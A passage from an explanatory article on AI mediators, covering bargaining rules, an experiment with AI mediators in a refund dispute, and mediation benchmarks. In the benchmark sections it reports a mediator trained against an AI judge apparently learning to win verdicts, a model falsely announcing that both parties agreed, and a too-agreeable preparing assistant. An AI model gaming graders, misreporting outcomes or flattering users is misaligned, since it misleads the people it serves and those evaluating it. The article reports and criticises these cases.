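- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing deals that the rule would not have chosen doesn't change the choice.

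The refund dispute over the basketball jersey, in which each side has 100 points, illustrates the rule. Both sides apologise in every package in the table. The buyer's chance of winning everything in a ruling is 50% in the 50–50 column and 80% in the 80–20 column.

| Package | Buyer | Seller | Product at 50–50 | Product at 80–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full refund, only the buyer's review comes down | 70 | 61.1 | **222** | Buyer refuses |
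| Partial refund, both reviews come down | 57.5 | 64.9 | 111 | Buyer refuses |
| Partial refund, both reviews stay up | 55.5 | 50.3 | 1 | Buyer refuses |
| Full refund, both reviews come down | 86 | 45.4 | Seller refuses | **152** |
| Full refund, both reviews stay up | 84 | 30.8 | Seller refuses | 43 |

At 50–50, the first package has the highest product, 20 × 11.1 = 222. At 80–20, the buyer won't take 70 points, and the solution becomes 86 points for the buyer and 45.4 for the seller, with a product of 6 × 25.4 = 152. The only change in the terms is that the seller's review now comes down as well, which gives the buyer 16 more points and takes 15.7 from the seller.

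The seller gains more from the second deal, 25.4 points against the buyer's 6, even though the buyer has the stronger case. This is because the buyer's stronger case already lets the buyer expect 80 points without a deal, and few packages are worth more to the buyer than that.

In Hale and Gratch's experiment, which supplied the weights, no ruling followed if talks failed, and a walk-away scored zero for both sides. With those scores, Nash's rule again picks the 70-to-61 deal. If a ruling would follow instead, the rule picks that deal whenever the buyer's chance of winning everything is between about 43% and 62%, and switches to the 86-to-45 deal just above that range. An AI therefore doesn't need an exact forecast of the ruling to recommend good terms, but if it forecast 55% when the true chance was 75%, it would recommend a deal that the buyer should refuse.

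### Bargaining power and the promise of a ruling

One reader of the Mediator.ai post complained that a Nash agreement isn't fair in the usual sense when one side cares deeply about the outcome and the other hardly cares but can block it. Another replied that the rule is right to take account of power, since ignoring it doesn't make it go away. Both are describing the disagreement point, which is what each party would have without an agreement. Nash's rule takes that point as given and divides what the parties gain by agreeing.

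This is an argument for an AI to keep its ruling available when two people have asked for one. Suppose one flatmate holds a disputed $100 deposit and nobody can make them return it. Without a deal, the holder keeps $100 and the other gets nothing. No payment from the holder can leave both better off, so Nash's rule gives the second flatmate nothing. If both have agreed to obey a ruling and each has an even chance of winning, the disagreement point is an expected $50 each. The outcome without a deal then depends on the merits of the case rather than on who holds the money. If the AI withholds its ruling until the two agree, the holder regains the advantage.

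A ruling doesn't remove every inequality. Suppose the two parties are dividing $100 that neither can touch until they agree. If both care only about the amount, Nash's rule gives them $50 each. If one is more afraid of ending up with nothing, so that their utility grows with the square root of the money, that person gets about $33 and the other gets $67. This is a reasonable prediction, because anxious people do tend to accept less, but it is hard to defend as advice from a neutral third party. Most people would be angry to learn that an AI had given them less because they sounded worried in the interview.

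### The rivals to Nash's rule

In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a rule that drops the fourth condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under their rule, a side's maximum gain is the most it could get without leaving the other worse off than with no deal. The settlement is the efficient deal that gives each side the same fraction of its maximum gain.

The two rules give different results when one side's largest possible gain is smaller than the other's. Say two flatmates are dividing a $100 refund from their landlord and will get nothing until they agree. One claims all of it and the other can claim at most $60. Nash's rule still gives each of them $50, because the $60 limit only removes deals that wouldn't have been the result anyway. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule divides the money in the ratio 100 to 60, so the first gets $62.50 and the second $37.50. Many people would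 find that fairer, since the first flatmate has the larger claim.

It also gives the second flatmate a reason to invent a larger claim. Raising the claim from $60 to $100 gets them another $12.50 under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule and nothing more under Nash's.

A third option, Kalai's egalitarian rule, chooses the deal in which the party that gains less gains as much as possible. Unlike the other two rules, it requires the neutral to compare one person's points with another's. Each side in the refund dispute has 100 points to divide only because the experiment was set up that way, so the seller's 30 points for a removed review may not represent as much relief as the buyer's 30 points.

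In the refund dispute, all three rules choose the same packages, 70 to 61 when the estimate of the ruling is 50–50 and 86 to 45 when it is 80–20. (At 50–50 no package makes the fractions exactly equal, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule chooses the one whose smaller fraction is largest.) Since the deal here depends on the estimate and not on the choice of rule, a developer with limited time should probably work on the estimate.

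### What it pays to misreport

All of these rules depend on information about what the parties want, and the parties may lie about it. Nash's rule is scale invariant, so a party gains nothing by exaggerating the importance of every issue by the same factor but can gain by misstating the issues' relative importance.

Suppose the expected ruling in the refund dispute is 50–50 and the seller lies to the AI about its priorities, saying that the refund is worth 50 points, removing the buyer's review 30, keeping the seller's own review up 5 and an apology 15. On those figures, the usual deal, with its full refund, gives the seller 50 points and therefore no gain, so Nash's rule selects a partial refund with both reviews removed instead. This raises the seller's score, by its real weights, from 61.1 points to 64.9 and lowers the buyer's from 70 to 57.5.

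Too big a lie can also lose the seller the deal. If the seller claims to care only about the refund, even a partial refund looks no better for the seller than the coin toss, and paying no refund leaves the buyer below 50 points. The AI finds no deal that benefits both, so the seller gets a ruling worth 50 points on average, when a deal would have been worth 61.

Exaggerating the disagreement point carries the same danger. A buyer who has an even chance but claims to expect 75 points rules out every package that the seller would accept. The risk of losing a good deal makes people somewhat more honest, but not reliably, because a careful liar can exaggerate without ruling out a deal.

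Even the jersey experiments, which pay people to pursue what they say they want, don't penalize them for misstating it. The scenario comes from *KODIS* (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025), a collection of disputes from 4,061 participants in more than 75 countries. Participants chose how to divide 100 points among the issues and earned a bonus of up to $3 according to how many of those points they won. A calculating participant would have put all 100 on whatever looked easiest to win, perhaps the apology. Most people probably didn't think of this, but marketplace users who went through the same process every month would have more time to.

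A better procedure can't remove the problem entirely. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a theorem about a buyer and a seller who each know privately what an item is worth to them, when neither can be sure that a sale would benefit both. It also applies to a settlement in which only the claimant knows the least they would accept and only the respondent knows the most they would pay. No procedure can have all four of these properties:

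- The two reach a deal whenever one exists that benefits both.
- Each does best by telling the truth if the other does.
- Neither expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider puts in money.

Suppose an AI asks both flatmates for their limits in a dispute over a $100 deposit, meaning the most one would pay and the least the other would accept. If the reported limits overlap, it settles on their midpoint. Each true limit is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. In the standard solution to this game, the payer reports two thirds of their true maximum plus $8.33, and the claimant reports two thirds of their true minimum plus $25. A payer willing to go up to $60 therefore reports $48.33, while a claimant willing to accept $40 reports $51.67. The AI finds no overlap and announces an impasse, although any figure from $40 to $60 would have suited both.

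With these strategies, the flatmates settle only when their true limits overlap by at least $25. They still get about 84% of the gains they would get if both were perfectly honest, and Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no voluntary, unsubsidised procedure does better in this example. So the theorem is no reason to stop asking people for their limits, but an AI should expect some impasses between people who could have agreed.

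Designers can try to reward frankness. Smartsettle ONE, an online tool that takes each side's offers in secret, favours the party that moves quickly towards the eventual settlement range. *Robot Mediator Settles Court Case for the First Time* (Bailey, 2019) describes how the tool settled a three-month dispute over unpaid counselling fees after ordinary mediation had failed. Rewarding frankness can reduce the incentive to hold back, but under the theorem it can't remove that incentive without losing some deals or adding outside money.

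A marketplace could supply that money. If a $10 voucher for each side makes it profitable to be honest, and a settled dispute saves the company more than $20 in staff time and lost customers, the company can afford the vouchers. It would then have to watch for buyers and sellers who stage disputes to collect them.

Two flatmates in a chat have no sponsor, but an AI can still limit what they can misrepresent. It can read the lease, the listing or the photographs of the damage and give both of them the same estimate of the ruling, so neither can gain by claiming a stronger case than the documents support. It still can't check how much someone minds a bad review.

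## An experiment with AI mediators in a refund dispute

Hale and Gratch avoided that last problem by showing their mediators how many points each side had assigned to each issue. They compared an AI mediator with novice human mediators and with no mediator in live arguments over the jersey.

### A dispute designed to go badly

The scenario comes from KODIS, where the buyer and the seller read different accounts of the same $75 sale. The buyer reads that the website clearly offered a Kobe Bryant jersey, and that the seller has since deleted Bryant's name and is lying about it. The seller reads that the website clearly described a Lakers jersey for no specific player, and that this buyer may be trying to extort a lower price. Each then learns that the other has posted an insulting review. The buyer's review calls the seller a "LIAR AND A CROOK", and the seller's review calls the buyer a "FRAUD".

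Both parties state their version as fact, and there is no original listing to check. Nobody could have determined who was right, so the scenario can't show whether a settlement gave someone less than a correct ruling would have.

About 18% of the human pairs in KODIS ended in impasse, although walking away left each person with only $0.70 of a possible $3 bonus. Hale and colleagues note that only 3.5% of pairs reached an impasse in a similar exercise where they were negotiating a deal and had no grievance. Buyers usually started out angrier than sellers, and most of the talks that failed were ones where the seller also responded angrily.

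### From commenting on disputes to joining them

Researchers first tested AI mediators on conversations that had already finished. In *AI-Mediated Dispute Resolution*, Hale, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that a GPT model chose to intervene more in KODIS disputes that were frustrating or ended in impasse. In March 2026 they published a longer report, *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, in which GPT-4 read each conversation one exchange at a time and rated the need for a mediator from 1 to 10. Its ratings averaged 5.5 in disputes that ended in impasse and 3.2 in those that settled. In a blind comparison, 71 of 106 people preferred its messages to those of novice human mediators. Tan, Westermann and colleagues (2024), in *Robots in the Middle*, had also found that models did better than human annotators in a blind comparison on 50 written disputes.

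Observers can judge which message looks more helpful, but not whether it would have worked on two angry people, so the same 2026 report also includes 98 live disputes with novice human mediators. Whether the mediator intervened made no real difference to the settlement rate, which was 81% with intervention and 77% without. Mediators seemed to do better when they intervened at about the same moments as GPT-4o would have. Disputes ended in impasse 11% of the time for the half whose timing was most like the model's and 29% of the time for the other half.

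That pattern was not statistically significant (p = .08), and it may reflect differences between the disputes more than differences between the mediators. In a calm conversation, neither a person nor a model has much reason to intervene, so their timing matches closely, and calm conversations tend to end well anyway. Mediators who intervened for the same reasons as the model also had fewer impasses. This objection applies less to that result because the analysis excluded disputes in which the mediator never intervened.

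### How the AI mediator worked

In the new experiment, GPT-4o played every buyer, because human buyers often don't get angry and Hale and Gratch wanted disputes that needed a mediator. People played the 164 sellers, of whom 55 had an AI mediator, 50 had a human one and 59 had none. The human mediators were other online workers with no training.

Both kinds of mediator received almost the same instructions. They were to let the parties resolve the dispute themselves if possible, and to intervene if the conversation became hostile or stuck, if the parties misunderstood each other, if one of them made impossible demands, or if someone asked for help. The AI mediator then worked in two steps:

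1. After each message from the buyer or seller, a small model, GPT-5 mini, rated from 1 to 10 whether to intervene.
2. If the rating was above 7, the larger GPT-5 wrote a message. Its prompt told it to be neutral and guide the parties to a voluntary agreement.

This kept the chat fast because the slower model ran only when there was something to write. After eight messages, either side could propose final terms or walk away.

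Nobody, including the mediator, received a bonus after a walk-away. A human mediator earned between $1.50 and $3 extra for an agreement, depending on how much of the possible joint gain the parties achieved. These mediators therefore had a financial stake in a settlement, which a neutral party asked to rule between two people should not have.

### Agreements

| Mediator | Disputes | Settled | Walked away | Impasse rate |
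|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 29 | 26 | 47% |
| None | 59 | 27 | 32 | 54% |
| Human | 50 | 21 | 29 | 58% |

Differences of this size could easily be chance (p = .53), and the experiment was too small to show whether the AI helped. Compared with having no mediator, the AI could plausibly have changed the impasse rate by anything from an 11-point increase to a 25-point decrease. Reliably detecting a real difference of 7 points would take about 800 disputes in each group. Observers may have been right that the AI's messages make agreement more likely, but the live test hasn't confirmed it.

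Even without a mediator, these disputes failed three times as often as those in KODIS. GPT-4o was probably a harder opponent than most people, since only about a fifth of the earlier live disputes with human buyers and novice mediators ended in impasse. All three groups faced the same AI buyer, so the comparison between them is still fair, but the effects might differ with a human buyer.

### Calmer sellers

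The clearest result in the AI's favour concerns emotion. GPT-4.1 scored the sellers' messages for six emotions, using a method adapted from *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (Rakshit, Hale and colleagues, 2025). Hale and Gratch combined anger, fear and sadness into one measure of negative emotion, from 0 to 1, and compared each seller's messages just before and just after the mediator intervened.

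Negative emotion fell from 0.24 to 0.18 with the AI mediator, but did not fall significantly with the human mediators. People may calm down a little after an outburst even if no one intervenes, so Hale and Gratch also had GPT-5 mini mark where it would have intervened in the disputes that had no mediator. Negative emotion did not fall significantly at those points either.

Joy and compassion rose from 0.09 to 0.14 among sellers with an AI mediator, but the rise did not differ significantly across the three groups. These sellers had also started lower than the others, and their 0.14 was no higher than the 0.15 average across all three groups after an intervention.

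The experiment's weak point is its emotion labels, which came from an AI. Hale and Gratch had 255 people rate a sample of 50 seller messages, and the AI's scores agreed with theirs moderately for anger (a correlation of 0.58), hardly at all for sadness (0.10) and not at all for fear (0.03). This matters because fear contributed as much to the result as anger did. Separately, each narrowly missed significance (p = .07). The AI mediator probably reduced anger, but human ratings of the same messages would be much better evidence.

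A calmer seller isn't always better off, either. Hale and Gratch themselves cite a survey in which most professional mediators encouraged people to express their emotions freely. Someone who has been cheated has good reason to be angry, and an AI doesn't help them by soothing them into a poor deal.

### Does the AI "expand the pie"?

Hale and Gratch also conclude that AI mediators "expand the pie", meaning they help the parties find joint gains. This should matter most when integrative potential is high. For example, if a seller puts 70 points on getting the buyer's review removed and 10 on each of the other issues, the integrative potential is about 0.59. If both sides apologise, a mediator who suggests a full refund in exchange for removing the buyer's review can help them reach a deal worth 160 points to the two of them together, compared with about 80 for a partial refund that leaves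 both reviews up.

Joint points rose more steeply with integrative potential under AI mediators than under human ones, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = .056). The difference was significant for the seller's points alone (p = .04) but not for the buyer's (p = .16).

Where priorities differed, the AI may have produced better agreements, more agreements, or both. More agreements would raise the joint points because a walk-away counted as zero for both sides. For a seller with average priorities, the worst package with mutual apologies is worth 97 joint points and the best is worth 131, so turning one walk-away into the worst of these deals adds more points than improving two deals from the worst to the best. Comparing only the 50 disputes that settled under a mediator would help to separate these explanations, though 50 is a small sample.

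The comparison also left out the disputes without a mediator. If the AI did better than untrained people, that may be partly because they hindered the parties. Comparing the AI with no mediator and with a trained mediator would be more useful.

The buyer in each conversation was also an AI. GPT-4o may accept a neatly packaged proposal more readily than an angry person would, especially when another model from the same company wrote it. Only repeating the experiment with human buyers would show how much of the gain depends on this.

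### What the mediators wrote

The AI and human mediators intervened about equally often, 7.1 times per dispute for the AI and 6.2 for the humans. But the AI mediator suggested a trade at 38% of its opportunities to intervene, compared with 7% for the humans, according to the AI that sorted the messages.

The AI's suggestions were also far more specific than the human mediators'. One offered a choice of two packages. The first began "Buyer posts a brief apology; Seller removes/updates the review the same day" and added a 20% store credit. The parties could answer that proposal with a yes or no. One human mediator wrote that "both the buyer and seller will have to make some compromises", which left the parties to work out the compromises themselves.

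The game's final agreement could not include some of the AI's terms, such as store credit, return shipping or an updated review, so the points probably understate how useful these ideas would be in a real dispute.

Good suggestions did not always work. In one dispute, the two sides more or less agreed about the money, but the talks failed over who was to blame. A human mediator had asked whether the seller would give a refund if the buyer returned the jersey. The seller agreed at once, but also wanted an apology and the review taken down. The buyer agreed to return the jersey but refused to apologise unless the seller admitted a mistake. The seller then refused to negotiate further, and the buyer walked away.

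Hale and Gratch suggest that the AI's trade suggestions may explain the higher joint points, but they did not test this. The AI also did about three things in an average message, such as asking for evidence, clarifying a point and proposing a next step, while human mediators did about one. Any of these could have helped, and so could the calmer tone. Researchers could test the explanation by comparing two versions of the same AI, one of them barred from suggesting trades. They should also hide the parties' points from the AI, since outside the laboratory it would have to ask for them.

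### Would people who asked for a ruling welcome this?

Hale and Gratch place AI mediators closer to the evaluative style because these mediators suggest solutions. Zena Zumeta's *Styles of Mediation*, the article they cite for the term, defines the style more broadly, as pointing out the weaknesses in each side's case and predicting what a court would do, with more concern for legal rights than for needs and interests. The AI in the experiment had no ruling to predict, and Hale and Gratch describe its approach as focused on interests, so it was evaluative mainly in that it proposed terms.

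For people who want a ruling, the terms an evaluative mediator proposes are less useful than the mediator's assessment of the dispute. Zumeta writes that supporters of evaluative mediation believe clients "want an answer if they can't reach agreement". If a seller asks whether the listing was clear and receives a proposal about return shipping, the question is still unanswered.

Experienced users of mediation seem to want a mediator both to suggest ways to settle and to assess the case. For the *Task Force on Improving the Quality of Mediation Final Report*, a task force of the American Bar Association (ABA) Section of Dispute Resolution surveyed people with long experience of civil cases, nearly all of them lawyers. According to the blog Mediator Blah Blah (2008), all of them found suggestions for resolving the issues helpful in at least half of their cases; 95% said the same of an analysis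 of the case's strengths and weaknesses, 84% of a recommended settlement and 60% of a prediction of the court's decision.

Those lawyers had gone to mediation to settle, and they could tell their clients when a suggestion was bad. Disputants' own reactions to suggestions and evaluations were mixed in the review of 47 studies. Wissler (2018), in *2017 Report of the ABA Section of Dispute Resolution Task Force*, counts seven positive findings, eight negative and twelve of no effect.

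Whether people chose mediation probably also matters. Zumeta describes a Michigan rule from 2000 under which judges could order parties into facilitative mediation but not evaluative mediation. Two people who asked an AI for a ruling did not choose mediation either, so the AI has good reason to ask before proposing packages. The case for asking is weaker than in Michigan if both know they can ignore a package and still get the ruling.

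The sellers in the experiment could not ask for a ruling, so even a mediocre suggestion was better for them than leaving with nothing. Hale and Gratch report no measure of the sellers' satisfaction, and the study ended too soon to detect whether they became dissatisfied later, as people did in Maryland after they were offered solutions. A version with a real listing to check, in which either side could stop the mediation and ask for a ruling, would show how many people prefer the AI's trades to a ruling.

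## Benchmarks of AI mediators and negotiators

Experiments with real disputants are slow and expensive. Hale and Gratch paid 164 sellers and still could not tell whether their AI mediator prevented impasses. Most researchers therefore have language models play the disputants as well, so they can cheaply run thousands of mediations and compare many mediators. The meaning of the results depends on the scoring, and most of these benchmarks reward agreement.

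Earlier negotiation benchmarks had no mediator. In NegotiationArena (Federico Bianchi and colleagues, 2024), two models bargain with each other, for example over the price of an item. Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues published games the same year in which several parties negotiate over several issues, including versions with a greedy or malicious player. Each party had private scores for the possible deals and a minimum score it should accept, so accepting a deal below that minimum counted as a mistake. The later mediation benchmarks mostly lack this feature.

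### ProMediConv

*ProMediConv* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 972 disputes from 15 Chinese books of mediation cases. Most are about neighbours, work, families, or estates and land, and they average 3.5 parties each. A language model rewrote each case as a dialogue. Its instructions included the agreement the real parties had reached and a statement that mediations typically end in agreement.

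To test a mediator, they simulate a case like this:

1. Language models play the parties, using profiles of who they are, what happened to them and what they claim. Another model picks the next speaker.
2. On its turn, the mediator chooses one of 11 strategies and writes a message that follows it. It can cite the law, bring in a friend of one party, or use "strategic ambiguity", which means glossing over who was right on minor points.
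3. An AI judge decides whether the situation has become worse, stayed the same, improved or reached a resolution.
4. The mediation succeeds if the judge finds a resolution within 20 turns. Otherwise it fails.

Wei and colleagues also place each party on a scale from 0, for denying all responsibility, to 3, for accepting the formal resolution. They measure how many steps each party moves between the start and the end, and average this over the parties and then over the cases. The table gives each mediator's results in the set-up where it resolved the most cases:

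| Mediator | Cases resolved | Average turns | Average steps towards acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProMediAgent | 90.7% | 10.3 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.9% | 10.5 | 0.90 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 85.2% | 10.7 | 0.82 |
| GLM-4 9B | 83.6% | 10.9 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 79.2% | 11.8 | 1.04 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.7% | 12.1 | 1.09 |
| Wisdom-Interrogatory (legal model) | 66.5% | 13.1 | 0.84 |
| Fuzi-Mingcha (legal model) | 63.0% | 12.5 | 0.49 |

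None of these is a current frontier model. The test set had only about 97 cases, so the gap between first and second place is about five cases.

Wei and colleagues built the winner, ProMediAgent, themselves. A small model picks the strategy and Qwen2.5 7B writes the message. After learning from the strategies in the dataset, it resolved 76.9% of cases. Reinforcement learning in the simulation raised this to 90.7%, but the reward came from the same AI verdict that decides whether a case counts as resolved. The parties' average movement rose only from 0.97 to 0.99 steps, so much of the improvement may come from getting better at winning a favourable verdict. Choosing strategies at random still resolved 67.7% of cases, which shows that the simulated parties settle rather easily.

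The AI judge's verdict can be wrong. In one case, two cats attacked a woman's dog, she kicked at them, and they bit her legs. She wanted their owner to pay all her medical costs. ProMediAgent took 14 turns to reach a deal in which the owner would pay part of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo took 12. It declared the owner mainly responsible and announced that both parties had agreed to compromise, although the owner had just accepted only partial responsibility. The AI judge gave both mediators full marks. Wei and colleagues call the second result a shortcut resolution, and its movement score was lower, at 1.5 steps compared with 3.0 for ProMediAgent.

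The better-scoring deal may not be a good one, though. The mediator's closing message leaves out how much the owner will pay. If the law entitled the woman to all her costs, she did worse than she would have under a correct ruling. Yet insisting on the full amount would have lowered the mediator's score, because the bottom of the scale includes people who persistently hold to their own view, and giving way counts as progress whether or not the person was right.

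### Scoring for satisfaction, consensus and litigation risk

In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) simulated more than 14,000 mediations, mainly with DeepSeek-V3. Their system, AgentMediation, is based on 330 civil disputes from a database published by China's Supreme People's Court. At the end of each mediation, each simulated party accepts or rejects the solution and rates its satisfaction. An AI judge rates how far the parties agree and how likely they are to go to court.

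Chen and colleagues then gave all the parties the same style of handling conflict. Satisfaction, consensus and litigation risk run from 0 to 100:

| Parties' style | All accepted | Satisfaction | Consensus | Litigation risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assigned style | 82% | 54.8 | 71.0 | 24.0 |
| Collaborating | 99% | 61.1 | 76.3 | 19.0 |
| Accommodating | 97% | 53.4 | 75.5 | 16.8 |
| Avoiding | 37% | 44.7 | 60.8 | 25.5 |
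| Competing | 11% | 35.0 | 33.0 | 64.0 |

Accommodating parties, who put the other side's interests first, had the lowest litigation risk but were slightly less satisfied than parties with no assigned style. Chen and colleagues call this surface-level consensus, in which people agree outwardly but remain unhappy. Training a mediator only to reduce litigation risk could produce one that gets people to give in.

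Going to court is also sometimes the right decision. When Chen and colleagues added misconduct such as deception to the disputes, acceptance fell to 36% and litigation risk rose to 53. By their measures the mediation went badly, but someone who has been deceived may have good reason to want a judge to decide the case.

AgentMediation includes one test that matters for rulings, which compares the laws the mediator cites with a list by human experts. DeepSeek-V3 found 30% of the listed provisions from memory and 36% with a legal search tool. A mediator that misses most of the relevant law can't reliably estimate for the parties what a court would decide.

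### Harder disputes and newer models

In *SoCRATES*, Yun, Park and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on harder cases. They wrote 40 disputes based on real ones from eight fields, and kept a dispute only if simulated parties failed to settle it in three attempts without a mediator. They then varied the conditions, for example by adding a third party or making the parties quick to anger. They ran each of eight mediators 600 times.

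The main score compares the final consensus, on a scale from 0 to 1, with and without the mediator:

consensus gain = (with mediator − without mediator) ÷ (1 − without mediator)

If the parties reach 0.4 on their own and 0.6 with help, the mediator has closed a third of the gap to 1. The best models averaged about that much, with GPT-5.4 mini at 34.4%, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 33.0% and DeepSeek-V3.2 at 31.9%. Qwen3 30B came last at 15.7%. Across models, the average was 41% for disputes over transactions and 17% for disputes within organisations. Tests that use only buyers and sellers, like the jersey dispute, therefore probably overstate how well AI mediators perform.

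It is hard to know how much of the remaining two thirds is the mediators' fault. Parties can reach an impasse because they overlooked a good deal or because there wasn't one. Yun and colleagues gave each party private priorities, chosen to keep the dispute resolvable, and a fallback if talks fail. Whether a settlement zone exists depends on these priorities and fallbacks, but the score uses neither. A mediator gets credit for an agreement that leaves one side worse off than its fallback, and no credit for recognising that the parties have nothing to gain from a deal.

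The score also can't show whether current models find efficient deals. If the parties to the jersey dispute accepted a partial refund with both reviews left up and no apologies, the consensus score would be as high as for the 70-to-61 deal, which is much better for both. Yun and colleagues already give each party 100 points to divide among the issues, so they could fairly easily calculate how much value a deal misses.

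*ProMediate*, by Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025), tests AI mediators in six negotiation exercises from Harvard Law School's teaching materials and measures how much consensus rises during the talks. When the simulated parties tended to avoid difficult topics, consensus rose by 17.5 points without a mediator, 14.3 with a basic one and 13.3 with one designed to be socially intelligent. When the parties were competitive, consensus rose most with the socially intelligent mediator, by 10.7 points compared with 6.8 without a mediator. Each figure averages only 30 conversations, but the benchmark is useful because intervening can lead to a worse result, which gives a mediator some reason to hold back.

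### Judging the message instead of the outcome

Other tests grade what the mediator writes without running a negotiation. Tan and colleagues compared GPT-4o with human annotators on 50 short disputes. Both could choose from 13 kinds of intervention, such as narrowing the issues or suggesting a break. Evaluators rated GPT-4o's choices at least as good as the annotators' in 62% of disputes, and its messages at least as good in 84%. None of the annotators or evaluators had experience in mediation.

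The evaluators tended to mark down messages that said who was at fault. In one dispute, A wanted B to delete a photo of A from social media, and B refused and made fun of A. The human annotator told B to delete it because keeping it without A's consent was illegal. GPT-4o suggested that B post a picture they both found funny instead. The evaluator preferred GPT-4o's message, which is understandable if the job is to mediate. But if A had asked whether B must take the photo down, only the human's message would have answered the question.

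Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025), in *From Moderation to Mediation*, came closer to testing both skills. They collected 737 hostile Reddit threads and had 12 models judge each quarrel, by identifying unfair claims and the points where it escalated, and write a message to calm it down. An AI judge scored the answers from 1 to 10 against principles written for each thread.

Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude 4.5 Sonnet tied for first with an average of 8.41, and Llama 3.2 3B came last with 7.81. GPT-5 scored 8.21, the same as Qwen3 4B, a far smaller model. Small models may be almost as good at this as large ones, but it seems more likely that the judge can't distinguish good answers from very good ones, since it was Llama 3 8B.

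### Preparing one side before the talks

*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) tested an AI mediator with real people, but only at the stage before negotiation. Students imagined a dispute with two flatmates over chores, guests and quiet hours, and spent 8 to 10 minutes with a mediator preparing to negotiate. In the first study, 20 students talked to a system built on GPT-4o and 18 to professional human mediators. Trust in the mediator rose by about two thirds of a point on a five-point scale in both groups. The AI's estimates of the students' preferences had 36% less error than the human mediators'.

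But the AI was too agreeable. It affirmed what the student said in 36.6% of its messages, compared with 18.9% for the human mediators. On average, students rated the disputed issues as slightly more important after talking to the AI, by 0.20 points, and less important after talking to a human, by 0.36. If an AI prepared both flatmates this way, each might arrive less willing to trade.

Bergen and Kraus then rewrote the prompts so that the AI would challenge vague answers and unrealistic hopes. In a second study with 22 students, affirmation fell to 16.8%. Trust still rose by 0.41 points, but the increase was no longer statistically significant. People may like a more useful mediator less. The study ended before the students met their flatmates, so it is unknown whether either version led to better agreements.

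### Choosing among written compromises

*Generating Place-Based Compromises Between Two Points of View* (Bhattacharyya, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,400 pairs of opposed views about public places. In one pair, one person feels safe in a close-knit neighbourhood, while another finds the local park threatening in the evening because of drug use. Claude 3 Opus wrote compromises for improving such places. In the most successful method, a second model scored how closely each draft matched the feelings in each view, and Claude revised the draft to bring the two scores closer together.

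Fifty people then rated the proposals while taking one side's point of view. Two compromises written with this feedback were the favourite in 37% and 40% of cases. The compromise from ordinary step-by-step prompting was the favourite in 18%, the one from a single prompt in 5%, and the other side's original proposal in none. Raters could not choose their own side's original proposal, so the study doesn't measure how often people would rather have no compromise.

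The neutrality measure has a similar problem. It is the difference between the two similarity scores, so it is zero whenever they are equal, even if the compromise suits neither side. It also gives both views equal weight, which may be fine for deciding how to improve a park, but not for settling a factual dispute, such as whether someone paid the rent.

### Simulated parties and AI graders

Simulated disputants don't behave quite like real ones. Chen and colleagues asked legal experts to write out how mediation might have gone in 20 real disputes, and other evaluators then compared these versions with the AI's. On most of the 18 criteria, the two were usually tied. But the AI's parties communicated more effectively in half the disputes, and the experts' parties in only 5%. The AI's parties were also better at avoiding offensive remarks. A mediator tested on such polite parties may do worse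 with two flatmates who are shouting at each other.

Some of the findings also result directly from the models' instructions. If a developer tells a model to compete and it rejects compromises, the result confirms that it can follow instructions. Chen and colleagues argue that their results fit several theories from social psychology, but the models' training data probably covered those theories, so the fit is weak evidence about people.

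AI graders work better for some measures than for others. Chen and colleagues compared theirs with legal experts on 50 cases per measure, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.67 for litigation risk, 0.52 for consensus and 0.36 for satisfaction. The experts agreed with each other no better on satisfaction, at 0.34, so people also seem unable to judge someone else's satisfaction reliably from a transcript. The cases had no real parties who could be asked how satisfied they were.

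The grader in SoCRATES, which evaluates each topic only when the parties discuss it, had a correlation of 0.82 with experts. It can reliably detect consensus, but it doesn't show whether the parties should have agreed.

An impressive message may not help either. In ProMediate, an AI judge rated how intelligently the mediator had intervened, and human raters broadly agreed with its ratings. But the ratings had almost no correlation (0.01) with whether consensus then improved faster. Liu and colleagues suggest that a good intervention can bring disagreements into the open before it helps. They may be right, but the low correlation is also a reason to be cautious about Tan and colleagues' 84%, which measures only how good the messages looked.

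### No credit for deciding

For *MedAIting with the Mediators*, Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 professional mediators. All of them assess whether a case is suitable for mediation before they begin, mainly by checking that the parties are willing. Many consider a mediation successful if the parties can talk to each other again, even without a signed agreement.

The benchmarks skip this step:

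| Test | What earns a good score | Credit for ruling or for finding that no fair compromise exists |
|---|---|---|
| ProMediConv | A resolution, and parties who move towards accepting it | None |
| AgentMediation | Acceptance, satisfaction, consensus and low litigation risk | None, though it checks the mediator's law |
| SoCRATES | More consensus than without a mediator | None |
| ProMediate | Rising consensus and well-judged interventions | None, though staying silent can avoid harm |
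| Tan and colleagues | A message that evaluators prefer | None, and naming who is at fault tended to cost points |
| Li and colleagues | A fair assessment and a calming message | Partial, for identifying unfair claims |
| Bergen and Kraus | Trust, confidence and correctly guessed preferences | None |
| Bhattacharyya and colleagues | A compromise that raters prefer | None |

The Reddit test comes closest, but every model does both tasks for every thread and never has to decide which one the people need. Muses-Bench is limited because the model is mostly told whose instructions come first. A model could do well on all of these benchmarks and still start mediating when two flatmates have asked for a decision.

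This is partly because the researchers set out to build mediators, which shouldn't lose points for mediating. But such scores become a problem when a developer uses them to choose or train a general assistant, which people will also ask for rulings. Training on them could teach the assistant to treat every conflict as a reason to seek agreement.

### A test with matched cases

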